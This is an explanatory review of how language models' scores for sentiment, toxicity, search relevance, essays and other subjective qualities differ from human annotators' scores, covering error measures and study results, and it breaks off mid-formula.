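# Positive errors in language models' ratings of sentiment, toxicity and other subjective content

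## What counts as a rating error, and what makes it positive

Large language models are computer programs that learn from text and respond to written instructions. People use them to give texts numerical scores for qualities such as how positive a film review is, how polite an email is, or how toxic (roughly, how rude or abusive) an online comment is. People used to do this work, and they often disagree about such qualities. Several studies have found that models give higher scores than people do. Others have found no difference, a small one or the opposite, so a general upward error is still a hypothesis. Testing it requires a definition of error that involves more than subtracting a person's score from a model's.

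### A text, a question and a scale

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, ran a typical version of the task. Ten people rated each of 501 sentences for sentiment, and fifteen people rated each of 521 sentences for toxicity, both on a scale from 1 to 7. For sentiment, 1 meant very negative, 4 neutral and 7 very positive. For toxicity, 1 meant not at all toxic, 4 moderately toxic and 7 very toxic. The researchers then asked ten language models much the same question.

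Annotators, the people who rate the texts, rarely all pick the same number, so researchers average their ratings or take the majority's answer to get a human reference score. The model's error on a text is its score minus the reference score. If the error is positive, the model has over-rated the text.

The annotators and the models answered similar questions, but one of the models' prompts described the scale differently. The annotators read a description of each of the seven points, and the top point for toxicity covered anything that many people would likely find offensive, as well as hate speech. The prompt described only the two ends of the scale, added three scored examples, and reserved 7 for explicit hate speech, dehumanisation or a direct attack. A gap between the two sets of ratings could come partly from this difference in wording.

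In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) distinguish bipolar qualities, which run between two opposites, from unipolar ones, which run from absence to strong presence. Sentiment and political leaning are bipolar, and toxicity is unipolar. The distinction matters most in the middle of the scale. If a model returns a 4 whenever the text gives it little evidence, it will give a bland sentence a 4 for both sentiment and toxicity. The sentiment rating means "neutral", which is about right, but the toxicity rating means "moderately toxic", which is three points too high.

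To compare scores from different scales, researchers usually stretch or shrink them to a common range. Jo and colleagues use the standard formula, in which $r$ is the raw score and $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest points of the scale:

$$z = \frac{r-a}{b-a}$$

Rescaling ratings to run from 0 to 1 turns both a 4 on a 1–7 scale and a 0 on a scale from -3 to 3 into 0.5. But people or models may not mean the same thing by equal ratings.

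### Higher numbers and kinder judgements

"Positive error" can mean a higher number than the human rating (over-rating) or a more favourable judgement than the human one (leniency). These coincide for sentiment, where a higher number rates the text as happier or more approving, but they are opposed for toxicity, where a higher number is a harsher judgement.

The direction of a rating scale is also arbitrary. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) describes a toxicity dataset that codes "Very Toxic" as -2 and "Not Toxic" as 1. On that scale a higher number is a more favorable rating, so a model that rates comments too harshly would have negative errors. Some qualities, such as formality, have no favorable end, since a formal email is neither better nor worse than a casual one.

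All of this bears on causes, since different habits would leave different patterns of error. On scales where 7 means "very positive" or "very toxic", the predictions look like this:

| Proposed habit of the model | Error on sentiment | Error on toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Picking high numbers, whatever the question | above zero | above zero |
| Judging texts kindly | above zero | below zero |
| Caution about harmful language | no clear prediction | above zero |

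A model that over-rates both sentiment and toxicity may tend to give high numbers on any scale, or it may rate sentiment too favorably and toxicity too cautiously for unrelated reasons. Over-rating toxicity is evidence against a general tendency to judge text favorably, since that would lower toxicity ratings.

The phrase "false positive" causes the same trouble. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had models mark answers to exam-style questions as correct or incorrect. A false positive in that task was a wrong answer that the model accepted, which is a lenient error, whereas in toxicity detection it is a harmless comment that the model flags, which is a harsh one. "False alarm" and "missed case" are clearer names for the two mistakes a toxicity detector can make.

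### Measuring the errors

Write $h_i$ for the human reference score of text $i$, $m_i$ for the model's score, and $e_i = m_i - h_i$ for the error. Over $N$ texts, the mean error is

$$\bar e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i$$

and it shows whether a model scores high or low overall. Vaugrante and Hagendorff call it bias, and they point out its weakness: errors in opposite directions cancel. A model that rates half the texts a point too high and the other half a point too low has a mean error of zero. They therefore also report the mean absolute error, which ignores direction:

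$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |e_i|$$

A program's mean error can be close to zero even when its individual scores are far off. TextBlob, an older program that scores sentiment from word lists and rules, had a mean error only 0.02 points from zero on a 1–7 scale, but its typical score was off by 1.46 points.

Neither measure shows how the errors spread out over the texts. Skewness does, at least in part:

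$$\text{skewness} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)^3}{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (e_i-\bar e)^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

Strictly, "positive skew" means that the errors have a long tail on the high side, though writers often use it to mean only that the average error is above zero. Skewness is calculated by cubing each error's deviation from the mean, which keeps the sign and magnifies large deviations, so a few big over-ratings among many small errors make skewness positive.

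When the answer is a label such as "harmful" or "harmless", researchers count mistakes instead:

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{harmless texts that the model labels harmful}}{\text{all harmless texts}}$$

$$\text{missed-case rate} = \frac{\text{harmful texts that the model labels harmless}}{\text{all harmful texts}}$$

The false-alarm rate and the missed-case rate have different denominators. If 900 of 1,000 texts are harmless and 100 are harmful, a false-alarm rate of 10% means 90 harmless texts are flagged, while a missed-case rate of 10% means 10 harmful texts are missed.

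The last measure concerns agreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement that researchers observe and $D_e$ is the disagreement they would expect by chance. *krippendorffsalpha*, an article on a software package for computing alpha, gives the version for numerical ratings, which measures disagreement by squared differences. $D_o$ then compares ratings of the same text, and $D_e$ compares ratings regardless of which text they belong to. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives about 0.

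A model can have a high alpha with human scores and still over-rate. Suppose the human scores are spread evenly over the points 1 to 7, and the model scores every text exactly 0.3 too high. The observed disagreement is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, the expected disagreement is about 8, and alpha is 0.99. Rank correlation, another common measure, would be a perfect 1, because it depends only on the order of the texts, which is the same for the model and the people.

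### Ten harmless comments

Now take ten harmless comments that every annotator scores 1 on a 1–7 toxicity scale. Model A returns 1 for nine of them and 4 for the tenth. Model B returns 1.3 for all ten. The usual summary figures can't tell these models apart:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | nine of 0, one of 3 | ten of 0.3 |
| Mean error | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.3 | 0.3 |
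| Skewness | 2.67 | undefined, as the errors do not vary |
| False-alarm rate, if 4 or more counts as toxic | 10% | 0% |

Only Model A has skewed errors. Model B uses the scale slightly differently from the annotators, and subtracting 0.3 from its scores corrects them all. Subtracting 0.3 from Model A's scores also brings its mean error to zero, but its mean absolute error rises from 0.3 to 0.54, because nine correct scores are now wrong and the tenth is still 2.7 points too high. Fixing Model A requires finding out what in the tenth comment caused the high score.

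Often a particular word raises the score. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) tested an early version of Perspective API, Google's toxicity scorer, on simple made-up sentences. More often than not, a harmless sentence containing the word "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence from the rest of the set. Subtracting the same amount from every score would not fix this, because the order would stay the same.

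The ten comments also sit at the bottom of the scale, where a model has no room to score too low. Any mistake there is an over-rating, even if the model has no tendency towards high numbers. Most comments in real collections also belong near the bottom. In the dataset that Borkan and colleagues released, 8% of about 1.8 million comments counted as toxic. A mean error slightly above zero on such data is therefore weak evidence that a model tends to rate too high. At the top of a scale, a rating can be too high by definition. No sentence in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's data had a human average of exactly 7, since that would take a 7 from every annotator, so a model that answered 7 always over-rated the sentence.

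### What the human number stands for

The human scores discussed so far are averages of how toxic people found a text. In Civil Comments, one of the most widely used toxicity datasets, the published score is instead the fraction of annotators who labelled a comment toxic, according to TensorFlow's page for the dataset. The comments come from a commenting tool for news websites, also called Civil Comments, which shut down in 2017 and made its comments public. Borkan and colleagues describe how Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, had annotators label each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". Jo and colleagues note that both "Toxic" and "Very Toxic" count towards the score.

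The score is the share of annotators who tick "Toxic" or "Very Toxic", so it is a poor measure of severity. If ten annotators all find a remark mildly toxic and tick "Toxic", it scores 1.0, the maximum, the same as a death threat that all ten call "Very Toxic". If another comment contains a coded slur that only three of the ten recognise, and those three tick "Very Toxic" while the others tick "Not Toxic", it scores 0.3.

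A model asked to rate how severe each comment is, from 0 to 1, might return 0.3 for the mild remark and 0.9 for the slur. Those are sensible answers to the question, but compared with the dataset's labels they are errors of -0.7 and +0.6. The sign of the mean error over thousands of comments then depends largely on the mix of comments, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a trait of the model.

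The scores are also coarser than they look. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported that three to ten people saw each comment, though some comments went to many more. With three annotators, only four scores are possible (0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1), so a model that returns 0.5 must be off by at least 0.17.

Jo and colleagues suspect that this mismatch partly explains why, in their results, model scores followed the human order of texts far less closely for toxicity than for sentiment, where the human number was an average of intensity ratings. That seems plausible, but they did not test it, and people also disagree more about toxicity, which would lower the correlation anyway. A direct test would be to ask a model what share of readers would call the comment toxic. Perspective API's scores have that meaning. According to its documentation, as quoted in a question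 on GitHub, a score of 0.8 means that eight in ten people perceive the comment as toxic.

Other datasets measure severity, but only by comparison. For a later competition, Jigsaw showed raters two comments at a time and asked which was worse, reasoning that people have different standards for toxicity. Ruddit, a collection of Reddit comments, has offensiveness scores from -1 to 1, computed from people's choices of the most and least offensive comments in small sets. Comparisons avoid the problem of differing standards, but they rank the comments without establishing where offence begins, so a mean error against such scores has no clear meaning.

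The sign of an error can depend on how the annotators' ratings are combined. Suppose six annotators rate a comment 1, two rate it 4 and two rate it 5. The average is 2.4 and the most common rating is 1. A model that rates the comment 2 has under-rated it by 0.4 compared with the average, but over-rated it by 1 compared with the most common rating.

### Why there is no single true score

Borkan and colleagues define toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation. Whether a comment meets that definition depends on the reader, and readers differ. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters disagreed in some way about 85% of comments. Researchers have traditionally treated low agreement as a sign of sloppy annotation. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*,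 object that this assumes a real answer exists and that anyone who departs from it is mistaken. They found that ratings of offensiveness vary with annotators' age and race, among other things, so a reference score partly depends on who the annotators were. Vaugrante and Hagendorff told their annotators that there were no right or wrong answers.

The comparison is still useful, because an average over annotators estimates how a certain population would rate a text, and a model can miss that target. The estimate is noisy, but the noise affects the mean error much less than the mean absolute error. Suppose individual ratings of a sentence have a standard deviation of 1 point. The average of ten annotators then has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. A model that returned the exact population average for every sentence would still show a mean absolute error of about 0.25, entirely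 because of which annotators happened to be sampled. Its mean error over 500 sentences would typically differ from zero by only about 0.014, because the noise cancels. In practice the noise cancels less well, since each person rates many sentences and one harsh annotator shifts all of them in the same direction, but the mean error is still much the more reliable measure.

The writer of a text may be a better authority than annotators on some questions, such as what the writer felt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, had 123 social media users label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then collected labels from six other people per post and from five language models. Both the people and the models matched the writers' labels poorly to fairly, but the models, all from 2023 or 2024, came closer for most emotions. This result may not carry over from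 emotion labels to sentiment scores. If it does, some of what researchers record as model errors are cases where the annotators misread the writer.

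## Model scores compared with average human scores

Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared ten recent models with human annotators on sentiment and toxicity and found mostly small errors in both directions. Larger errors occur when models judge other qualities, also in both directions. For example, models have over-rated search results and under-rated school essays.

### Ten models on sentiment and toxicity

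Vaugrante and Hagendorff had xAI's model Grok 4.1 write 600 sentences of varying sentiment and 600 of varying toxicity. They set aside 99 sentiment sentences and 79 toxicity sentences as a pool of scored examples for the prompts, leaving 501 and 521 for the test. They recruited annotators through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each annotator rated 50 sentences, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

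The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss 120b from OpenAI, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.7 Flash from Google, and four models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 27B and GLM-5.3. Each model rated every sentence using three prompts, ranging from a bare question to a long set of instructions, and four scales. For each quality, there were 120 combinations of model, prompt and scale, which the researchers call judge designs. The models produced more than 120,000 scores in total. The researchers converted every score to the annotators' 1–7 scale before comparing it with the human scores.

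The human averages were steady enough for this purpose, even though individuals disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha among the annotators was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. Take alpha as the reliability $r$ of one person's ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychological testing, then gives the reliability of an average over $k$ people:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

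This comes to 0.98 for sentiment, with ten people rating each sentence, and 0.97 for toxicity, with fifteen. So a shortage of annotators is unlikely to be the main reason when a model's scores differ from these averages.

The judge designs had small mean errors. Ignoring sign, these averaged 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity, or about 1% and 3% of the length of the scale. Only 7% of the 240 designs had a mean error larger than 0.3 points. The largest, 0.76 points, came from Claude Sonnet 5 rating toxicity with the bare prompt on a scale numbered from -3 to 3. That scale raised toxicity scores by 0.31 points on average. Excluding it reduces the average size of the toxicity error from 0.16 to 0.11 points.

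Scores for single sentences were less accurate than these averages, in which scores that were too high mostly offset scores that were too low. The mean absolute error for single sentences was 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity.

Two thirds of the designs differed from the annotators by a statistically significant amount, but with 500 sentences even a trivial difference can be significant. The researchers therefore also used the rank-biserial correlation, which ranks the errors by size and compares the sum of the ranks for positive errors with the sum for negative ones. By that measure, 24% of designs showed a medium or large effect. The correlation reflects how consistently the errors go in one direction more than how large they are. A model that scored nearly every sentence 0.1 points too high would show a large effect, although an error that small would rarely matter to anyone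 using the ratings.

Older toxicity classifiers did much worse than the language models. Detoxify, an open-source program trained on Jigsaw's comment data, scored the sentences 1.03 points below the annotators on average, and Perspective API scored them 0.82 below. Even with the bare prompt, which included no scored examples, the language models' average error was 0.21.

Some of the classifiers' shortfall is probably an artefact, however, because the researchers converted the classifiers' probabilities to the 1–7 scale as if they measured severity. If annotators rate a snide sentence 3 and one reader in ten would call it toxic, the ideal Perspective score is 0.1. That converts to 1.6, which counts as an under-rating of 1.4 points.

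The test sentences also limit how far the results apply to real comments. A model wrote them on request, so they are short and presumably tidier than what people post online, where slang, irony and missing context make rating harder. The researchers left out the most toxic sentences to protect the annotators. This may make the toxicity errors slightly more positive, since sentences near the top of the scale leave the least room for over-rating.

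The sign of a model's error may also depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the text being rated. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) studied feedback written by teaching assistants and by language models. A model acting as rater scored the assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and the models' feedback higher. Those were ratings of quality, and it is an open question whether the same happens with sentiment or toxicity.

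### Which way each model leans

Vaugrante and Hagendorff write that each model tends either to over-rate or to under-rate, and does the same for both sentiment and toxicity. They plot the signed values in a chart, but their appendix tables give only the sizes, without signs. A few other numbers in the paper allow a partial check of the claim.

One of these is how often changing the model reversed the sign of the error, which was 83% of comparisons for both sentiment and toxicity. The figure is presumably the share of the 12 combinations of prompt and scale in which the ten models did not all err in the same direction, since 10 out of 12 is 83%. It can't be a share of all pairs of models, because among ten models at most 25 of the 45 pairs can have opposite signs. If the figure does count combinations, then in ten of them some models scored the sentences too high on average while others scored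 the same sentences too low, which is hard to reconcile with a general upward error.

The rating-scale results also support the idea that models have tendencies, but not consistent ones. With the same prompt, a model's error kept the same sign on all four scales in 60% of cases for sentiment and 47% for toxicity. If positive and negative signs were equally likely and independent, this would happen in 12.5% of cases.

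The sizes of the errors are less helpful. Qwen 3.8 27B had the largest average error on both tasks, 0.10 points for sentiment and 0.23 for toxicity, and it was the only model that did no better on toxicity without the -3 to 3 scale. Among the other nine models, those with large errors on one task did not tend to have large errors on the other. Claude Sonnet 5 had the second-largest error on sentiment, at 0.09, but the smallest on toxicity excluding the -3 to 3 scale, at 0.06. Three models had an average error of only 0.05 on sentiment, small enough that a slightly harsher group of annotators might have reversed the sign.

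The claim that every model errs in the same direction on both tasks is therefore better supported for a model with large errors, like Qwen, than for one with errors close to zero. The shared direction helps narrow down the cause, since a tendency to judge text kindly would, on its own, push the two errors in opposite directions.

Models already differed in this way in 2024. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to label old books and newspapers for violence and four kinds of prejudice, each on a scale from 0 to 3. Claude 3 Haiku tended to score higher than the human annotators, often giving a 3 where they had not. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to score too low, and Llama 3.1's scores were close to the annotators'. The comparison used only 15 passages, and newer models have since replaced all three, so it is mainly of historical interest. Still, a researcher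 who had tested only one of these models could have concluded that language models over-rate toxicity or that they under-rate it, depending on the model.

### Other evidence on sentiment and emotion

Few other recent studies of sentiment report a signed error. Psychologists have asked models to rate words for valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how stirring they are), but usually report correlations with human ratings. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) gave five models rating tasks that people had done with words and images. For one standard list of English words, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.90 for valence and 0.79 for arousal. The models' repeated ratings of an item varied less than ratings from different people.

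*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who collect such ratings, likewise treats a correlation above 0.9 as a mark of quality. It adds that noise in the human ratings limits the correlation. If their reliability is 0.8, even a perfect model's expected correlation with them is at most $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$.

In *Using AI to replicate human experimental results* (2025), people and an OpenAI model rated the valence of slow verbs, such as "drag" and "creep", and fast ones, such as "fly" and "zoom". The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.96, but the model rated slow verbs in descriptions of physical movement an average of 1.42 points lower than people did (3.14 versus 4.56).

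*Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found errors on the negative side, in a task where models had to call texts positive or negative. When "Yes" meant positive, the models called 23% of texts positive, about 17 percentage points fewer than people did. After the researchers swapped the answers so that "No" meant positive, the models called 59% positive, about 20 points more than people did. Much of the apparent negativity came from a preference for the word "No", although the analysis also found a lean towards negative judgements, whichever word expressed them.

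Models over-rate some individual texts. *REGARD* (2026), a study of the emotional tone in which models write about different regions, compared the average of two models' ratings with human ratings for 300 items. On a passage about Uzbeks in Kazakhstan, the models' valence score was 0.90 out of 1 and the human score was 0.43. The paper's explanation is that people sensed ambivalence behind the diplomatic wording. The example comes from a list of the larger disagreements, so it doesn't show how often models misread polite prose.

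### Formality and search relevance

Formality is a useful comparison because neither end of its scale is more favourable, so a kind rater has no reason to lean towards either. Ranade's 2025 MIT thesis, *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for the Assessment of Subjective Qualities*, compared several families of models with people at rating how formal a text is and at writing text to an intended level of formality. The models did well overall but tended to err towards "more formal". A reference scale describing the levels improved both people's and models' performance.

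Overrating formality would by itself make a model's writing too casual, so it cannot also explain writing that is too formal. Suppose a model rates every text one level more formal than people do and has no other fault. Asked for a text at level 3, it would write one that it would rate 3 and people would rate 2. If its writing is too formal instead, there must be some other influence, perhaps a default towards formal prose that is separate from the way the model rates texts.

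The errors are much larger for search relevance, meaning how well a passage answers a search query. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on passages from TREC, a series of public tests for search systems. Human assessors had graded the passages from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Depending on the model and the year of the test, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the assessors had, and 5% to 12% lower. The mean error was between +0.46 and +0.90 points, or 15% to 30% of the scale.

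Part of this must come from the bottom of the scale, where every error is an over-rating. The models rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade, but they often called it slightly or moderately relevant. Merging grade 0 with 1 and grade 2 with 3 removed many of the errors, so those ratings were off by only one grade.

The models were better at choosing between two passages. When they picked the same winner in both orders of presentation, they were right 85% to 93% of the time. But in 24% to 45% of pairs their answer changed with the order, and Yu and colleagues counted these as ties. This suggests that the models seldom chose the worse passage and more often failed to distinguish clearly between the two.

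The models' judgements also depended on length. Relevance scores tended to fall when another model shortened a passage while keeping its meaning, and low scores tended to rise when it padded the passage out. The models' confidence was similar whether they were right or wrong. They gave their false "relevant" verdicts an average probability of at least 0.87, close to the figure for their correct ones.

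All four models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the smallest model that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested had 27 billion. The large errors may therefore be due as much to the models' size as to the difficulty of judging relevance. Testing current large models on the same passages would help to separate the two causes.

### Judging people's work

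Models often give high marks when they judge quality. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate chatbot answers from a dataset in which each question has a preferred answer and a rejected one. On a scale from 1 to 10, some models gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Without human scores on the same scale, there is no way to tell whether those marks are too high, because an answer can deserve a 7 and still lose to a better one.

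Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to place the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, into fifths by their performance in 2024, from 1 for the worst fifth to 5 for the best. By definition, each fifth should hold 20% of the executives, and the average rating should be 3. The model put 0.2% in the bottom fifth and 3.4% in the next, and its average rating was 3.57. Rating five executives at a time raised the share in the bottom fifth only to 0.8%.

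These ratings are arithmetically too high, but not necessarily higher than a human manager's. Supervisors in companies also rarely use the lowest grades. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned this pattern from human writing about performance, which tends to contain few harsh judgments.

In a second study, GPT-5-mini was told to write job applications at five levels of quality, and a separate copy of the model then rated them. Applications meant to be in the bottom fifth mostly got a 2 or a 3. The regression in the paper implies that applications rated one at a time scored about 0.7 points above their intended level on average, with most of the excess at the low end. However, the intended level is a doubtful standard, because a model that writes fluent prose by default may be unable to write a truly bad application. If so, some of these ratings were fair.

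The leniency does not appear in their third study, which compares the model directly with people. Workers on a crowdsourcing site had typed out text from blurry images. Human raters saw a worker's results on one page out of ten, along with the average for all workers, and rated the worker's whole performance from 0 to 100. The true answer was the percentage the worker had got right, so the human score could be wrong. GPT-5-mini later received the same information.

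Workers got 42.5% right on average. For a worker whose visible page matched that average, the paper's regressions imply a human rating of about 43, or about 52 when the raters knew that their rating would set the worker's bonus. The model's rating was between 42 and 43 in both situations. Measured against the raters who knew about the bonus, the model has an error of roughly -10 points, even though its rating was accurate and the raters were being generous.

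Results for Arabic are closer to ordinary leniency, though the method itself produces some of it. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) collected 302 answers from three models to questions about Egyptian and Iraqi culture and dialect. A native speaker and then five models graded each answer using the same list of criteria. Scores are percentages of the available points and can be negative because errors lose points. Human grades averaged 36.2%.

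| Model acting as grader | Mean error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | -1.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.1 |
| Qwen Plus | +6.6 |

Four of the five were lenient, but the penalties in this scheme make leniency the more likely error. The human grader wrote them after reading the answer, to cover mistakes it contained, and so always marks those mistakes as present. On these criteria, a model can only match the human score or, if it misses the error, give a higher one.

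One Iraqi question asked for the slang names of two banknotes. The answer from Meta's Muse Spark met none of the criteria and incurred all six penalties, for a score of -26 out of 37. This was the lowest possible score, so any disagreement with the human grader would have raised it.

Each answer also had only one human grader, and Abdoli and colleagues found that the Egyptian graders were more lenient than the Iraqi ones. An error of two or three points could easily be due to who graded the answer.

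Elsewhere the average error is close to zero. In *PsychAgent* (2026), a paper on an AI counsellor, Gemini 3 and two people rated the quality of counselling sessions run by several AI systems. Gemini 3's ratings were on average 0.022 points lower than one person's and 0.043 points lower than the other's. The error varied somewhat between systems. Gemini 3 rated two of the AI counsellors slightly higher than the first person did, and a third 0.17 points lower.

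### Essays, where models score low

Some of the largest negative errors occur in essay scoring. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used 258 essays by learners of English in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, including grammar, vocabulary and cohesion (how well the ideas hang together). Three models then scored the essays using the same descriptions of the levels. On average, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the essays 0.54 levels lower than the raters did, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 0.93 lower, and GPT-5.6 Luna 1.04 lower. The paper's headline figures are larger, up to 1.28 levels, because it rounds human averages up when they fall halfway between two levels.

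Human raters gave the essays a 4 or a 5 about a quarter of the time, while the three models almost never did. The models also gave lower scores than people did on five other collections, which included chatbot replies, whole conversations and long answers to questions. On a seventh collection, their scores were about the same as people's or slightly higher.

The next table puts the main results on a common footing by dividing each error by the length of its scale.

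| Quality | Source | Standard of comparison | Mean error | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Vaugrante and Hagendorff | 10 annotators | 0.07 in either direction | 1% |
| Toxicity | Vaugrante and Hagendorff | 15 annotators | 0.16 in either direction | 3% |
| Search relevance | Yu and colleagues | trained assessors | +0.46 to +0.90 | +15% to +30% |
| Job applications | Rilke and Sliwka | intended quality | about +0.7 | +18% |
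| Essays | Rao and Callison-Burch | two trained raters | -0.54 to -1.04 | -14% to -26% |

The errors for sentiment and toxicity, the two qualities researchers most often ask models to score, are the smallest in the table. The large errors, some positive and some negative, come from tasks where a rater needs to know what counts as good for a particular purpose.

Comparisons like these measure the size and direction of an error but don't establish its cause. On the essays, for example, the models' scores were closest to the raters' on cohesion, at about 0.3 levels too low, but were 0.8 to 1.7 levels too low on grammar. The level descriptions for cohesion list features a reader can look for, such as transitional words. For grammar, level 3 is just "some errors in grammar and usage", and the instructions describe level 5 as "native-like". Trained raters may have learned how many errors are normal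 for a teenager who is still learning English, while the models had only the written text and may have applied the standard of a native speaker.

Rao and Callison-Burch offer this as one possibility. Others are that the models interpret the descriptions too literally, tend to avoid top marks, or share some tendency from their training data. The researchers say their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. As one test, they propose giving the same descriptions to people with no training as essay raters. If those people also scored the essays low, the cause would be what the descriptions leave out.

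The researchers also tested Decider, a Perplexity model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Decider is a fine-tuned version of Qwen 3.8 27B, which had the largest errors in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, but it scored the essays only 0.23 levels lower than the raters did. The researchers cannot explain its success, which complicates any explanation that applies to all models.

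The error can also vary with the human ratings. Two of the collections that Rao and Callison-Burch used contain short chat replies that people had rated as dull, somewhat interesting or interesting. The models got the same instructions for both. In one collection, people had given the top rating 59% of the time, and the three models and a fourth program scored 0.7 to 1.0 levels too low. In the other, people had given it 35% of the time, and the same four were at most 0.3 levels too low. Because the instructions were the same, the difference must come from the replies or from the people who rated them.

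## Category labels: false alarms and missed cases

Researchers often ask a model for a label instead of a number, such as whether a tweet is hate speech. Over-rating then means calling too many harmless texts hateful. One can picture the model as scoring how hateful each text seems and applying the label when the score passes a cut-off. A model with a lower cut-off than the annotators' raises many false alarms and misses few hateful texts, while a higher cut-off does the reverse. A model that is bad at telling hateful texts from harmless ones will make both mistakes often, wherever its cut-off lies.

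### Three small models and two labels

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three open models, Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct, on six tasks from TweetEval, a collection of tweets with human labels. The tasks were hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony, with 280 to 860 tweets each. Each model was tested on each task with four prompts: a plain instruction, one that described the model as committed to safety and avoiding harm, one that described it as a text-classification function, and one that let it reason briefly before answering.

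With the plain prompt, the models made these errors on the two harmful-language tasks:

| Task | Model | Missed-case rate | False-alarm rate | Separation $d'$ | Cut-off $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 1.2 | +0.1 |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 1.4 | -0.9 |
| Hate speech | Qwen | 6.5% | 53.3% | 1.4 | -0.8 |
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% | 1.3 | +1.2 |
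| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% | 1.5 | +0.2 |
| Offensive language | Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% | 1.5 | +0.1 |

The last two columns are not Kotte's. They apply signal detection theory, a standard way of separating how well a judge can tell two things apart from how readily the judge says yes. If $m$ is the missed-case rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function, then

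$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(1-m) - \Phi^{-1}(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(1-m) + \Phi^{-1}(f)\right]$$

A model with a negative $c$ applies the harmful label readily, and one with a positive $c$ applies it sparingly. The separation hardly varies across the table, so these models are about equally good at telling harmful tweets from harmless ones. They differ mainly in how readily they apply the label, because the cut-off varies a lot.

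Kotte calls Zephyr lenient and says that Mistral and Qwen over-correct, but the task matters about as much as the model. All three models' thresholds were roughly one unit higher for "offensive" than for "hate speech". Even Mistral and Qwen missed offensive language at a higher rate than they raised false alarms about it. The prompts named the labels without defining them, so the annotators of the hate-speech tweets may have used a narrower definition than the models did. For example, a model might label an abusive tweet hateful even though it attacked nobody's race or sex, while the annotators considered it harmless.

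With the safety prompt, the share of tweets that each model labeled hate speech fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. If caution about harmful language caused the false alarms, the share should have risen. But the changes are small for a sample of 500 tweets, and the prompt also mentioned fairness, which could make a model less likely to apply the label.

The models labelled tweets about abortion "against", "favor" or "none", and they chose "none" too often. Annotators had labelled 67.5% of the tweets as against abortion, while Zephyr labelled 27.9% that way and Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9%. No prompt brought any model closer than 13.6 points to the annotators' figure. This resembles choosing the middle of a two-ended scale when in doubt, though the result comes from 280 tweets about one topic.

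All three models are small, with 7 billion parameters each. They also differ in their base models, training data and post-training, so Kotte does not claim to know which of these causes the different errors. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) are also wary of attributing differences between models to safety training alone.

### Errors that cancel

Social scientists often use labels to estimate how common something is. If a share $p$ of texts is truly hateful, a model with missed-case rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$ will report the share

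$$\hat p = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$$

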